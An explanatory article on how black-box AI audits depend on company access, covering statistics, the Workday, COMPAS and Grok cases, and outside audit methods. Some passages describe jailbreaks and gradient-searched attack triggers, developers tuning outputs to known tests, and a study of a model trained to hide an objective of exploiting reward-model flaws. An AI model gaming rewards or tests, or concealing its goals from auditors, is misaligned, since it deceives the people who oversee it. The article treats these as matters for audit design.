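# How black-box AI audits depend on the companies they examine

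## Black-box audits and what only the company can supply

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system against a standard, such as a law, an industry norm or the maker's own claims about the product. In a black-box audit, the auditor judges the system only by its inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives the examples of prompting ChatGPT and reading its replies, and observing the ratings that a hiring algorithm assigns to job applicants. Regulators, journalists, academics and paid consultants carry out audits, and how much they can learn depends a good deal on the company that runs the system.

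Workday, a US software company, sells employers a system for handling job applications, and some of its features use AI to compare applicants with a job posting. Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, reported one jobseeker's allegation that the software had excluded him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him. Such an applicant has his own application and any reply from the employer, but he doesn't know whether the software scored him, what score it gave him, or how it scored the other applicants.

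Workday has used this in court. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's filings of 10 November 2026, in which Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and that each customer switches on and configures the AI features. Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The company offers this as a reason to stop the applicants from suing as a group, and the judge will not hear the matter until March 2027. But it is probably a fair description of what applicants can see, because an automated rejection and a human one look the same to the person who gets them.

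Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot without asking the company, for example by putting the same question in forty different ways and noting which wordings change the answer. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a page of advice from the US telecommunications agency, says that researchers need no special access for adversarial tests of public systems, but that full assurance will often require the company's collaboration.

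A chatbot's reply comes from several parts: the model, usually a system prompt (standing instructions that the company places before the user's text), perhaps a filter on inputs or outputs, and sometimes a routing rule that picks which of several models will answer. An outside auditor sees only the final text. She cannot read other users' questions, test a model that the company has not released, or be sure that the system has not changed since she tested it.

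### Four kinds of access

The standard vocabulary comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. Workday's applicants have less access than this, because they see an employer's decision while the software's output stays with the employer.

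White-box access is full access to the model. It covers the weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves), the activations (the numbers the model computes while processing a particular input) and the gradients, which show how a small change in an input or a weight would alter the result. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see what abilities appear. Grey-box access is anything between black-box and white-box access. For instance, an auditor might see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, but not the weights that produced it.

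Casper and colleagues add a category for material around the model, which they call outside-the-box access: source code, documentation, training data, deployment details, the company's internal test results, and help from its technical staff. This category is separate from white-box access rather than a level above it, since an auditor could have all the weights without knowing what data the company trained on, or read all the documentation without ever running the model.

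One of their examples shows how the kinds of access differ in use. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, she can claim to be conservative in some conversations and liberal in others, then compare the replies. She has found a problem if they differ, but otherwise she knows only that these particular conversations did not trigger it. With white-box access, she can test whether a classifier can recover the user's claimed politics from the model's internal activations. If it can't, she has stronger grounds for thinking that the model will not pander in this way. Outside-the-box access would let her see whose judgements went into the training data, which might explain a bias she had already found.

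Researchers define these labels differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, allow that a black-box auditor may sometimes see the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, class access to the chain of thought as grey-box. They also count training data as part of white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues class it as outside-the-box access. A list of what the auditor had access to is therefore more useful to a reader than the label.

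Black-box access remains common even when companies invite outsiders to evaluate their most advanced models. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators often get no deeper access, little technical information and only days to finish. Researchers disagree about whether black-box access is enough. Cen and Alur treat it as the minimum for a meaningful audit, while Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more.

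### What a system did and what it would do

An audit can be retrospective, covering what a system did, or prospective, covering what it would do, either before release or in situations that have not yet come up. The two kinds of question can sound almost the same. "Did this tool pass over women last year?" is retrospective, and nobody can answer it without records of last year's applicants. "Would this tool mark down the same CV if it carried a woman's name?" is prospective, and an auditor who can query the tool could answer it in an afternoon by submitting pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the name.

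The evidence similarly divides into historical data and test data. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) defines historical data as data collected while an employer or employment agency uses a hiring tool to assess people, and test data as any other data in a bias audit. For AI systems generally, historical data means records of real use, such as logs, past decisions and transcripts, and test data means inputs that someone made or chose for the audit.

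Historical data covers only the situations that happened to arise, and the company usually holds it. Test data can cover rare or extreme cases, but the results depend on the auditor's choice of inputs, and a poor choice makes them misleading. The kind of question doesn't always determine the kind of data, since an auditor can use historical inputs to ask a prospective question by running last year's real applications through this year's version of a tool.

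A common statistic in audits of hiring tools is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. (Where a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, New York's hiring rules use the share of each group that scores above the median.) The city's own worked example, in New York City's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, has a tool that selected 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women:

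Selection rates: men 667 ÷ 1,390 = 48%; women 555 ÷ 1,181 = 47%

Impact ratio for women: 47% ÷ 48% = 0.979

So the tool selected women at about 98% of the rate for men. The only difficulty in calculating this is getting the four counts it uses, and in this example the vendor supplies all of them, from data it gathered from several employers. The calculation also leaves out 250 people whose sex or race was missing from the records. If all 250 had been women and the tool had selected 75 of them, the figure would have been about 92%. An auditor who gets only the finished table can't tell whether that was the case.

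### Invited and uninvited auditors

An outside auditor is anyone who examines a system but does not work for the company behind it. Some are invited, meaning they work under an agreement with the company. The rest are uninvited and may be journalists, academics, campaign groups or regulators.

Published work on auditing has no standard terms for this difference. Cen and Alur call auditors "external" if the company hires them and "third-party" if it does not. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, use the terms the same way and describe third-party auditors as working without the company's knowledge or approval. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" to mean nearly the opposite, an independent organisation with deep access to non-public information, usually under a contract with the developer. A "third-party audit" may therefore be the work of a reporter with a few test accounts or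 of a consultancy working inside the company under contract.

Uninvited auditors are independent of the company and choose their own questions, but they can use only what they can reach from outside, and the company can sometimes cut off that access. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying how its advertising system might amplify political misinformation. The company said their methods, which included automated data collection, broke its terms of service. Regulators, unlike journalists, may have the legal power to demand information rather than just request it.

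Invited auditors see more, and some, known as embedded assessors, work inside the company with access to internal systems and staff. But Farley and Lansang point out that an auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to publish narrow and positive findings. Brundage and colleagues add that even when the fee does not depend on the result, an auditor may suspect that future access does.

### What the company can grant or withhold

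The company largely controls four things that auditors want: records of past use, the system as it is deployed, information about how the company built and runs it, and permission to publish.

Outsiders need records of past use to determine how a system treated people in general, as opposed to the few who complained. Partial records may lack the information needed to settle a dispute. For example, the Workday case includes an age discrimination claim that more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained through discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, contained no ages, so their expert did not analyse age.

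Deployment access is the ability to examine a system as it actually runs, with its real version, settings, safeguards and users. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot how to make a poison and the chatbot refuses. The model may lack the information, it may have the information but be trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have caught the request before it reached the model. These explanations have very different implications for safety, but the auditor can't tell them apart from outside. Casper and colleagues note that black-box access does not let an auditor study a filter separately from the rest of the system. The company can resolve the question by showing how the parts fit together and supplying a second version with the filter off. The auditor then needs some way to confirm which results apply to the version that the public gets.

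Information about how a company built and runs a system can explain behaviour that outsiders notice but cannot account for. Cen and Alur recount that around 2017, one of the formulas that ranked posts in Facebook's News Feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The change amplified emotional content, and the company's own data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to include misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and a whistleblower made it public in 2021. Someone studying the feed from outside might well have noticed that angry posts did well, but the information about the weighting was in the company's files.

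Permission to publish matters mostly to invited auditors, whose contracts may require it. Some contracts let the company remove information from the auditor's report before anyone else reads it. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. Farley and Lansang cite HireVue, a seller of software for assessing job candidates, which released selected findings from an audit that was already limited in scope. Critics dismissed the audit as little more than publicity.

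Companies have real reasons to withhold information. One is users' privacy. NTIA observes that an auditor checking whether a system discriminates in its loan advice may need personal data about the applicants. Another is trade secrets, which even limited access can expose. Charnock and colleagues note that an auditor who sees only the model's word probabilities may be able to work out details of its size and architecture. A third is security, since a description of how a safety filter works would also help anyone trying to get past it, and a model without its safeguards is dangerous if misused.

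Casper and colleagues think that companies can manage much of this risk, for example by keeping the weights on their own servers while auditors run tests through a controlled connection. Companies could still refuse for a less creditable reason, which is to preserve plausible deniability. Farley and Lansang quote Cathy O'Neil, who founded the auditing firm ORCAA, as saying that lawyers tell her a company would lose that deniability if an audit found a problem it could not fix. She calls this the most common reason she does not get an auditing job.

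## Working out what evidence a claim needs

A company will probably refuse a request for full access, and many audits don't need it. A narrower request is easier to justify. To define one, the auditor writes down the claim she wants to check, lists the evidence that would disprove it, and identifies who holds that evidence.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" connected with ChatGPT (Tangermann, *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users*). Nobody could check this claim as worded, because "mitigate" could mean that ChatGPT now replies better to people in distress or that fewer people come to harm by using it, and the remark gives no amount. A checkable version would be "ChatGPT's replies to users who talk about suicide break the company's guidelines 65% less often than they did in mid-August."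 OpenAI published an estimate much like this two weeks later.

Two samples of real conversations, one from August and one from October, would refute the claim if the same graders found a smaller drop than claimed. Scripted conversations could provide weaker evidence against it, because real users may not write like the auditor's invented ones. The auditor can run scripted conversations herself, at least on the current version, but only OpenAI has the real ones, apart from those individual users have saved.

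When the company holds the evidence, the auditor can negotiate for it, look for a legal power to demand it, or narrow the claim to one she can support herself. For example, she could claim only that the version available on 3 November gave unsafe replies in 4 of 200 scripted conversations.

| Claim | What would refute it | Who holds the evidence | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | Very little, since a better prompt might still succeed | Anyone who can query the model | Black-box |
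| The model cannot do X | One success, by any method | Mostly the company, which can retrain the model and switch off its safeguards | White-box, including fine-tuning |
| The tool scores matching applicants alike | Pairs that differ only in sex or race but get different scores | Anyone who can query the tool | Black-box |
| The tool selects men and women at similar rates | Unequal selection rates among real applicants | The employer or vendor | Historical data, or black-box access plus the real mix of applicants |
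| The company did not train the model on Y | Y in the training data | The company | Outside-the-box |
| X happened to Y users last month | A different count from the logs | The company | Historical data |

Of the first two claims, "cannot" is harder to prove than "can", because one success proves that a model can do something, while a hundred failures may only mean that the auditor prompted it badly. Casper and colleagues point out that developers train models to hold back harmful abilities, which can resurface through jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safety training) or after fine-tuning (further training) on a few new examples. An auditor checking a "cannot" claim therefore wants to fine-tune the model herself, though even then a negative result would not prove the claim.

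*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) sorts testing techniques by the access they need. Red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour) needs only queries. Using gradients to look for a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) needs grey-box access. Tracing an answer through the groups of neurons that produced it needs white-box access.

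### The audit as a hypothesis test

Once the claim is clear, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. Cen and Alur treat this as a hypothesis test, the standard statistical method for choosing between two competing statements. They write the requirement as a function g of the system f, built so that the system complies when g(f) is zero or less. If the rule is that a tool may select men and women at rates no more than 5 percentage points apart, g is the size of the gap minus 0.05. The two statements are then:

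Null hypothesis: g(f) ≤ 0 (the system complies)

Alternative hypothesis: g(f) > 0 (the system does not comply)

The auditor keeps the null hypothesis unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it, which Cen and Alur compare to a legal presumption. If the null hypothesis is that the company complies, the burden of proof is on the auditor, and a company that hands over nothing will pass. If the null hypothesis is non-compliance, the company has to produce enough evidence to clear itself.

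New York City's law on hiring tools requires a yearly bias audit. The city's rules call for enough historical data to make the audit "statistically significant", but don't specify the null hypothesis. Cen and Alur observe that if the null hypothesis is compliance, employers have an incentive to release as little data as they can. A test can reject a null hypothesis but can't confirm it, so an auditor who presumes that a tool is fair can't get a statistically significant finding that it is, however much data she has.

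The test can fail a system that complies (a false positive) or pass one that doesn't (a false negative). A common approach is to cap the false positive rate, often at 5%, and choose the test that catches the most noncompliant systems within that cap. Neither rate is meaningful without assumptions about how the evidence was produced, such as that the test cases resemble the tool's real applicants. Cen and Alur make these assumptions a formal part of the audit because the auditor can use them to identify what further information is needed.

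Suppose a company says its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. An auditor runs 100 conversations and finds no dangerous advice. If she presumes compliance, the chatbot passes. But a chatbot that failed in 1 of every 100 conversations, ten times the limit, would still pass her test about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). If she presumes non-compliance, she needs about 3,000 conversations without dangerous advice to pass it.

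### What a clean run of queries rules out

The figure of 3,000 comes from a simple rule. If a system fails with probability p on each query, and the queries are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n queries is (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants the largest p that would still give her a clean run at least 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an auditor runs 10,000 queries and finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce 30,000 failures. The true number could also be zero, and the auditor can't distinguish between the two from this test. To lower the bound to one failure in 100 million uses, the auditor would need about 300 million queries without a failure.

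The bound holds only if the queries resemble real use. Suppose that 5% of real conversations are very long, and that the system fails in 2% of those but never in shorter ones. It would then fail in 100,000 of every 100 million conversations. An auditor who ran 10,000 short conversations would find no failures and report an upper bound of 30,000. The bound also doesn't cover people who are trying to make the system fail, since they choose queries that they expect to cause failures.

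Casper and colleagues write that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Here the assumption is that the audit's queries resemble real use, and the company usually has the records needed to test it.

### Testing the wrong population

The same assumption causes problems in fairness audits, even when the auditor has plenty of data. A hypothetical tool sorts applicants into a high band and a low band, then approves 80% of the high band and 20% of the low band, regardless of group. The high band contains 75% of group A's applicants and 50% of group B's.

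Group A: (0.75 × 80%) + (0.25 × 20%) = 65% approved

Group B: (0.50 × 80%) + (0.50 × 20%) = 50% approved

Impact ratio for group B: 50% ÷ 65% = 0.77

An auditor who doesn't know these proportions might submit equal numbers of high-band and low-band test applicants from each group. The tool would approve 50% of each group, giving an impact ratio of 1.0. Under the 80% rule, a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. The tool would therefore pass her test even though its ratio for real applicants is below 0.8.

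Her figure shows that the tool treats applicants in the same band alike. But the outcomes for the two groups also depend on who applies, which she had to guess.

*P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite et al., 2025) calls this error population bias. It measures the distance between two populations by α, the largest difference between any event's probability in one population and its probability in the other, and proves that an auditor's estimate of unfairness can be off by α. The proof uses an extreme case. The model is fair to people without a certain trait, but among people with the trait it approves one group and rejects the other. No real applicant has the trait, but a share α of the auditor's test cases do, so she measures a gap of α between the groups when the true gap is zero.

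The error can also be larger than α. If groups A and B are the same size, the real applicants and the auditor's test applicants differ by 0.125 on this measure, but she misses a gap of 0.15.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found the same problem in US census data. They trained a model on people in California to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, then compared how often it predicted a high income for men and for women. The true gap was 0.01, but estimates based on people from other states were wrong by about 0.13 on average. With data from Nebraska, South Dakota, Wyoming, North Dakota, Idaho or Utah, the error was large enough to fail a model that should have passed. Their pass mark was a gap of 0.2, based on the 80% rule. This is a loose reading of the rule, since the tool in the example above has a gap of only 0.15 and still fails on the ratio.

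They also simulated an auditor who knows which values each characteristic can take but not how common they are, so she picks each value with equal probability. As the number of queries grew, the estimate settled on a wrong figure. A larger sample reduces random error but not population bias, and the auditor can't see this bias in her own results. She needs to know the real mix of applicants, which Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest the company could supply in a form that protects privacy.

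### Whether queries are enough

Cen and Alur argue that every audit should include queries to the finished model, because nothing less shows how that model behaves. Models that share training data, a training procedure or an architecture can still differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on the developer's other choices. An auditor who had read about all three could spot obvious flaws, but she couldn't tell whether the finished model complies with a rule. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car; an auditor with the weights can also inspect the parts.

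Cen and Alur also see practical advantages in querying a model, because queries reveal little about trade secrets and a regulator can keep using the same test after a company redesigns its model. They add that a hiring manager who knows about an audit can mark applications more fairly than usual, whereas an AI system's answers are guaranteed to match its ordinary behaviour. This last claim is too strong, because, as Casper and colleagues warn, a developer who knows the tests can change the system's output on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Cen and Alur themselves list manipulation as future work.

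An auditor who can only query a model can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Casper and colleagues say such auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and so they miss failures with unusual triggers. An auditor with access to the model's gradients can use an algorithm to search for those triggers, including apparent gibberish that no human tester would think to type. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading models of 2023, by searching this way on open models, whose weights anyone can download, and then used the attacks on the closed ones.

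Querying a model is also an unreliable way to learn why it behaves as it does, because a language model's explanation of its own answer often doesn't match the process that produced it. Casper and colleagues worry that a weak audit can be worse than none if it gives regulators and the public unjustified confidence in a system.

The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Cen and Alur state that black-box access isn't sufficient in every context, and that it can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful. Both groups think the depth of access should depend on the purpose of the audit.

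Cen and Alur differ from Casper and colleagues on how often an audit needs more than black-box access. Cen and Alur consider access to the whole training process often unnecessary. Their main example is New York's hiring law, where the claim is about selection rates, and they see no clear need for anything beyond queries if the auditor knows the real mix of applicants. Casper and colleagues are more concerned with rare failures and hidden abilities, where a set of queries that reveals no problems proves little. Each position seems right for its own kind of claim. White-box access doesn't guarantee an answer, and Casper and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that scaling up a thorough analysis of a model's internals was an open challenge.

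Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*). The teams didn't know what the objective was or how the researchers had trained the model.

The objective involved reward models, separate models that score a chatbot's replies during training. The researchers first trained the chatbot on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as a tendency to score recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The chatbot also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores and not just separate habits.

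Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, attacking the model with prompts, and using a tool that breaks its activations down into recognisable concepts. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

This is evidence for Casper and colleagues' view, but only one team worked under the black-box condition. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The researchers later found that the model would reveal its objective if they had it write the user's side of the conversation. This doesn't require access to the weights, but ordinary chat products don't usually allow it.

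### Figures that only the company can compute

Querying a model or inspecting its weights can't show how many real users had a particular experience. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applied these percentages to 800 million weekly users and got 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the three numbers would count them more than once.

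OpenAI describes its method only briefly. It wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing each kind of sensitive conversation, and reviewed its definitions with outside experts. Its system then flags conversations that seem to fit. OpenAI says that these conversations are hard to measure because they are rare, that its estimates may change materially, and that the system has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases.

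At rates this low, false alarms could greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose 0.07% of users are in crisis, and the system catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.16% of all users, more than double the true rate, and most of those flagged would not be in crisis. OpenAI's post doesn't give the system's error rates, so readers can't correct for them.

The post also estimates that replies falling short of the company's guidelines have become 65% to 80% less common in real conversations. Outsiders couldn't repeat that estimate. OpenAI also had clinicians compare replies to difficult test conversations, and they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. Outsiders could run a similar comparison with their own conversations and clinicians, though those clinicians might grade differently, since OpenAI's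 experts agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, a policy brief by researchers from several universities, illustrates the evidence available to outsiders. The researchers ran tens of thousands of tests on commercial chatbots and concluded that the chatbots do not reliably respond appropriately to people in crisis. Their evidence from real use came from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm.

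Hospital records are another source of evidence. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* puts the prevalence of AI psychosis at 0.013% among patients with a psychosis diagnosis in their records, and describes this as converging with OpenAI's estimate. The similarity doesn't confirm much, because the two figures measure different things. The hospital figure covers diagnosed patients whose records link worsening psychosis to AI, whereas OpenAI's covers anyone whose messages in a given week show possible signs, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to them.

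Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, answered the company's assurances with "Prove it" in a *New York Times* essay that Tangermann quotes. Adler called the figures a good first step but objected that OpenAI had published no rates from earlier months for comparison. In the essay, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*, he asks for regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter. *About Chatbot Psychosis*, by Raicu, quotes his earlier, more general complaint that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

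Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) describes a letter in which state attorneys general asked AI companies to allow independent audits as part of a plan to deal with sycophantic and delusional outputs. OpenAI has since published more of its own data, including a first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, which Chakarian covered in October in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026).

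The Stanford brief asks for auditors to have access to the models, but that access wouldn't show how many users are in crisis. An auditor would also need the taxonomies, the counts for earlier months under the same definitions, and samples of the conversations that OpenAI's system flagged and of those it didn't. The unflagged sample is needed to estimate how many cases the system misses, and it would have to be very large. If the system missed a tenth of a group that makes up 0.07% of users, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would contain, on average, fewer than one missed case.

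## Gathering evidence without the company's help

Outsiders can collect some evidence without the company's permission, although they can't count crises in ChatGPT's logs. They can create accounts that imitate users, copy what a system publishes, ask real users to share what they see, request records from public bodies, or build a substitute for the model.

### Test accounts

A test-account audit, also called a sock-puppet audit, uses invented users to find out whether a system treats people differently. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot is more careful with teenagers. She registers 50 accounts with a stated age of 15 and 50 with a stated age of 35, then sends the same 20 messages from each. Graders score the replies without knowing which account received them. She also compares the adult accounts with one another, because a chatbot can answer identical users differently.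 A gap between the age groups matters only if it is larger than this variation.

Because the auditor decides which accounts list their age as 15, she can show that the stated age caused the difference in replies. She can't tell from this how many real teenagers get careless replies, since they write differently from her invented ones and some lie about their age.

The company can also object that no real person behaves like the test account. X, formerly Twitter, sued the watchdog group Media Matters over a report that advertisements had appeared beside extremist posts. X alleged that the group had used an account that followed only extremists and large brands, and had kept refreshing the feed until ads appeared beside extremist posts. If so, the test still showed that this could happen, but not how often ordinary users saw it.

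### Scraping public output

Scraping means using software to copy information from a website. Auditors can use it to collect an AI system's responses to real users, if those responses are public. Most chatbots reply privately, but in the first days of 2026, users were replying to public posts on X to ask its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress the people in photographs, and Grok's account was posting the results publicly.

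The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online harm, took a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It used AI to help sort them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the resulting counts, from which anyone can repeat the extrapolation:

Sexualised images: 12,995 ÷ 20,000 = 65%; 65% of 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

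Sexualised images that appeared to show children: 101 ÷ 20,000 = 0.5%; 0.5% of 4.62 million ≈ 23,000

CCDH published the first estimate as 3,002,712, which is far more precise than the method allows. The second is based on only 101 images, so sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Both estimates also depend on the total of 4.6 million and on how CCDH and its software classified images as sexualised or as appearing to show a child.

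Others counted Grok's sexualised images at about the same time, using different methods. The New York Times (2026) used one AI model to find pictures of women among 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January and another to identify which of those were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. It conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts contained sexualised images of women. Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, examined a single day of Grok's posts for Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

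| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Estimate | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 11 days | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 3.0 million | 11,400 |
| The New York Times | 9 days | Sexualised images of women | 1.8 million | 8,300 |
| Oh | 24 hours | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 160,000 | 6,700 |

The estimates are reasonably close given their different dates and definitions, and only a very large error would bring any of them down to a few hundred an hour.

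SpaceDaily noted that CCDH did not say how many of the images Grok had made without the consent of the people pictured. The 65% is a share of the images Grok posted, not the share of sexual requests it granted. To work out the share of requests granted, an auditor would need the requests Grok refused and the images it made in private.

Timing also mattered. According to The Independent, X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, so an auditor who started on 15 January would have been testing a different system.

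### Data donated by users

Every user's social media feed is different, so auditors can't collect these feeds by scraping public pages, but they can ask users to share them. In March 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, released a browser add-on that copied volunteers' Instagram feeds and sent them to a database. About 1,500 people installed it over 14 months.

AlgorithmWatch concluded from this data that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures showing their bodies in particular ways, and that politicians probably reached more people if their posts contained no text. Facebook, which owned Instagram, denied both findings and said the research was flawed, but did not list the flaws.

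An auditor testing how a feed ranks posts needs to know which posts the volunteers could have seen as well as which ones they did see. Suppose 20% of the posts from the accounts a volunteer follows show swimwear, but 30% of the posts in her feed do. The ranking probably favours swimwear, but this could be because of a general rule or because she tends to linger on such pictures. AlgorithmWatch says it could not audit Instagram's algorithm precisely.

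New York University's Ad Observatory used the same method for political advertising on Facebook. Whitford reported in *Facebook Disables NYU Research Accounts* that the observatory's researchers asked more than 6,500 volunteers to install a browser extension. The extension copied the advertisements each volunteer saw and Facebook's explanation of why it had shown them.

Laura Edelson, who helped lead the project, said in VICE News' *Facebook Decides to Let Research Project Collecting Ad Targeting Data Continue* that the project had begun publishing advertisements missing from Facebook's archive. Donated data works well for this kind of check because one missing advertisement is enough to show that an archive is incomplete. It works much less well for estimating how many advertisements are missing, because volunteers choose to take part and may not resemble other users. A browser extension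 also misses whatever people see in a phone app.

Chatbot users can donate their transcripts in the same way. The 19 people whose chat logs featured in the Stanford brief had all reported psychological harm, so their logs can show how a harmful conversation develops but not how common such conversations are.

### Public records and the COMPAS dispute

If a public body uses the system, the law may require that body to release its records. The best-known audit that used such records examined COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The company Northpointe made COMPAS, and courts and jails in several American states used it.

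*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes how the news organisation ProPublica requested COMPAS scores from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. The reporters received scores from 2013 and 2014 for 18,610 people, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They then searched public court records for later arrests, matching people by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 of these matches by hand, 3.75% were wrong.

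The main analysis covered more than 7,000 people over two years. Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* reports that 61% of those COMPAS had predicted would reoffend did so. For violent crime, the figure was 20%. The errors also differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of black defendants.

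Northpointe replied that COMPAS was fair by a different measure, since a black defendant and a white defendant with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Both sides could be right. Consider two groups of 100 people:

Group A: 50 reoffend. The tool labels 50 people high-risk, and 30 of them reoffend.

Group B: 20 reoffend. The tool labels 20 people high-risk, and 12 of them reoffend.

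In both groups, 60% of the people who receive the label reoffend, so it is equally accurate for each. But the tool wrongly labels 20 of the 50 people in group A who don't reoffend (40%), and only 8 of the 80 in group B (10%). When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can equalise all of these measures. Different records would not have settled which measure matters most.

ProPublica also made a mistake in processing its data, as *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed. The reporters meant to include only people they could follow for two years, but they applied this rule only to people who had not reoffended. A person scored too late to be followed for two years therefore stayed in the data only if the police had arrested him again, which made reoffending look more common than it was. The mistake did not affect the 45% and 23% figures, because ProPublica calculated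 them only among people who had not reoffended.

Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, argue that disputes like this arise largely because auditors have too little access, which seems only partly right for COMPAS. The argument about fairness was over definitions, and ProPublica made the two-year mistake in handling records it already had. Other researchers could find it because ProPublica had published its data.

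A records request works only where a public body holds the records, and the law may exempt some of them. It would not work against most of the private employers that use Workday's software.

### Rebuilding the model

An auditor with enough examples of a system's inputs and outputs can train a substitute model to predict the outputs. She tests the substitute on examples she held back from training, and if it predicts those well, she studies it in place of the original. She can then run tests that she can't run on the real system, such as changing only a person's age to see how the score changes.

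A substitute model can mislead the auditor because different models can fit the same examples. A substitute that agrees with the original 95% of the time could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 5% of the cases. The auditor may also lack some of the original's inputs, in which case the substitute will rely on whatever data she has that correlates with them.

COMPAS illustrates both problems. Using a statistical model to adjust for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending, ProPublica reported that black defendants were 77% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score for violent crime. Other researchers then tried to reconstruct the COMPAS formula from the Broward County records. They had people's ages, criminal histories and scores, but not all the answers to the questionnaire behind each score.

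Researchers who reconstructed Northpointe's COMPAS formula from records found that scores did not fall with age in a straight line, although Northpointe had described the formula that way. Once they allowed for the curve, the scores did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. They could not be certain, because a formula that fits the records might still not be the one Northpointe used. Access to the real formula would have settled the question.

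### How companies stop outside audits

Most of these methods involve automated copying or false accounts, and companies' terms of service often forbid both. In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the group's Instagram project broke the ban on automated data collection. Facebook also argued that the add-on violated European privacy law by collecting pictures from people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that volunteers were only sharing their own feeds, and that its server deleted other people's data on arrival.

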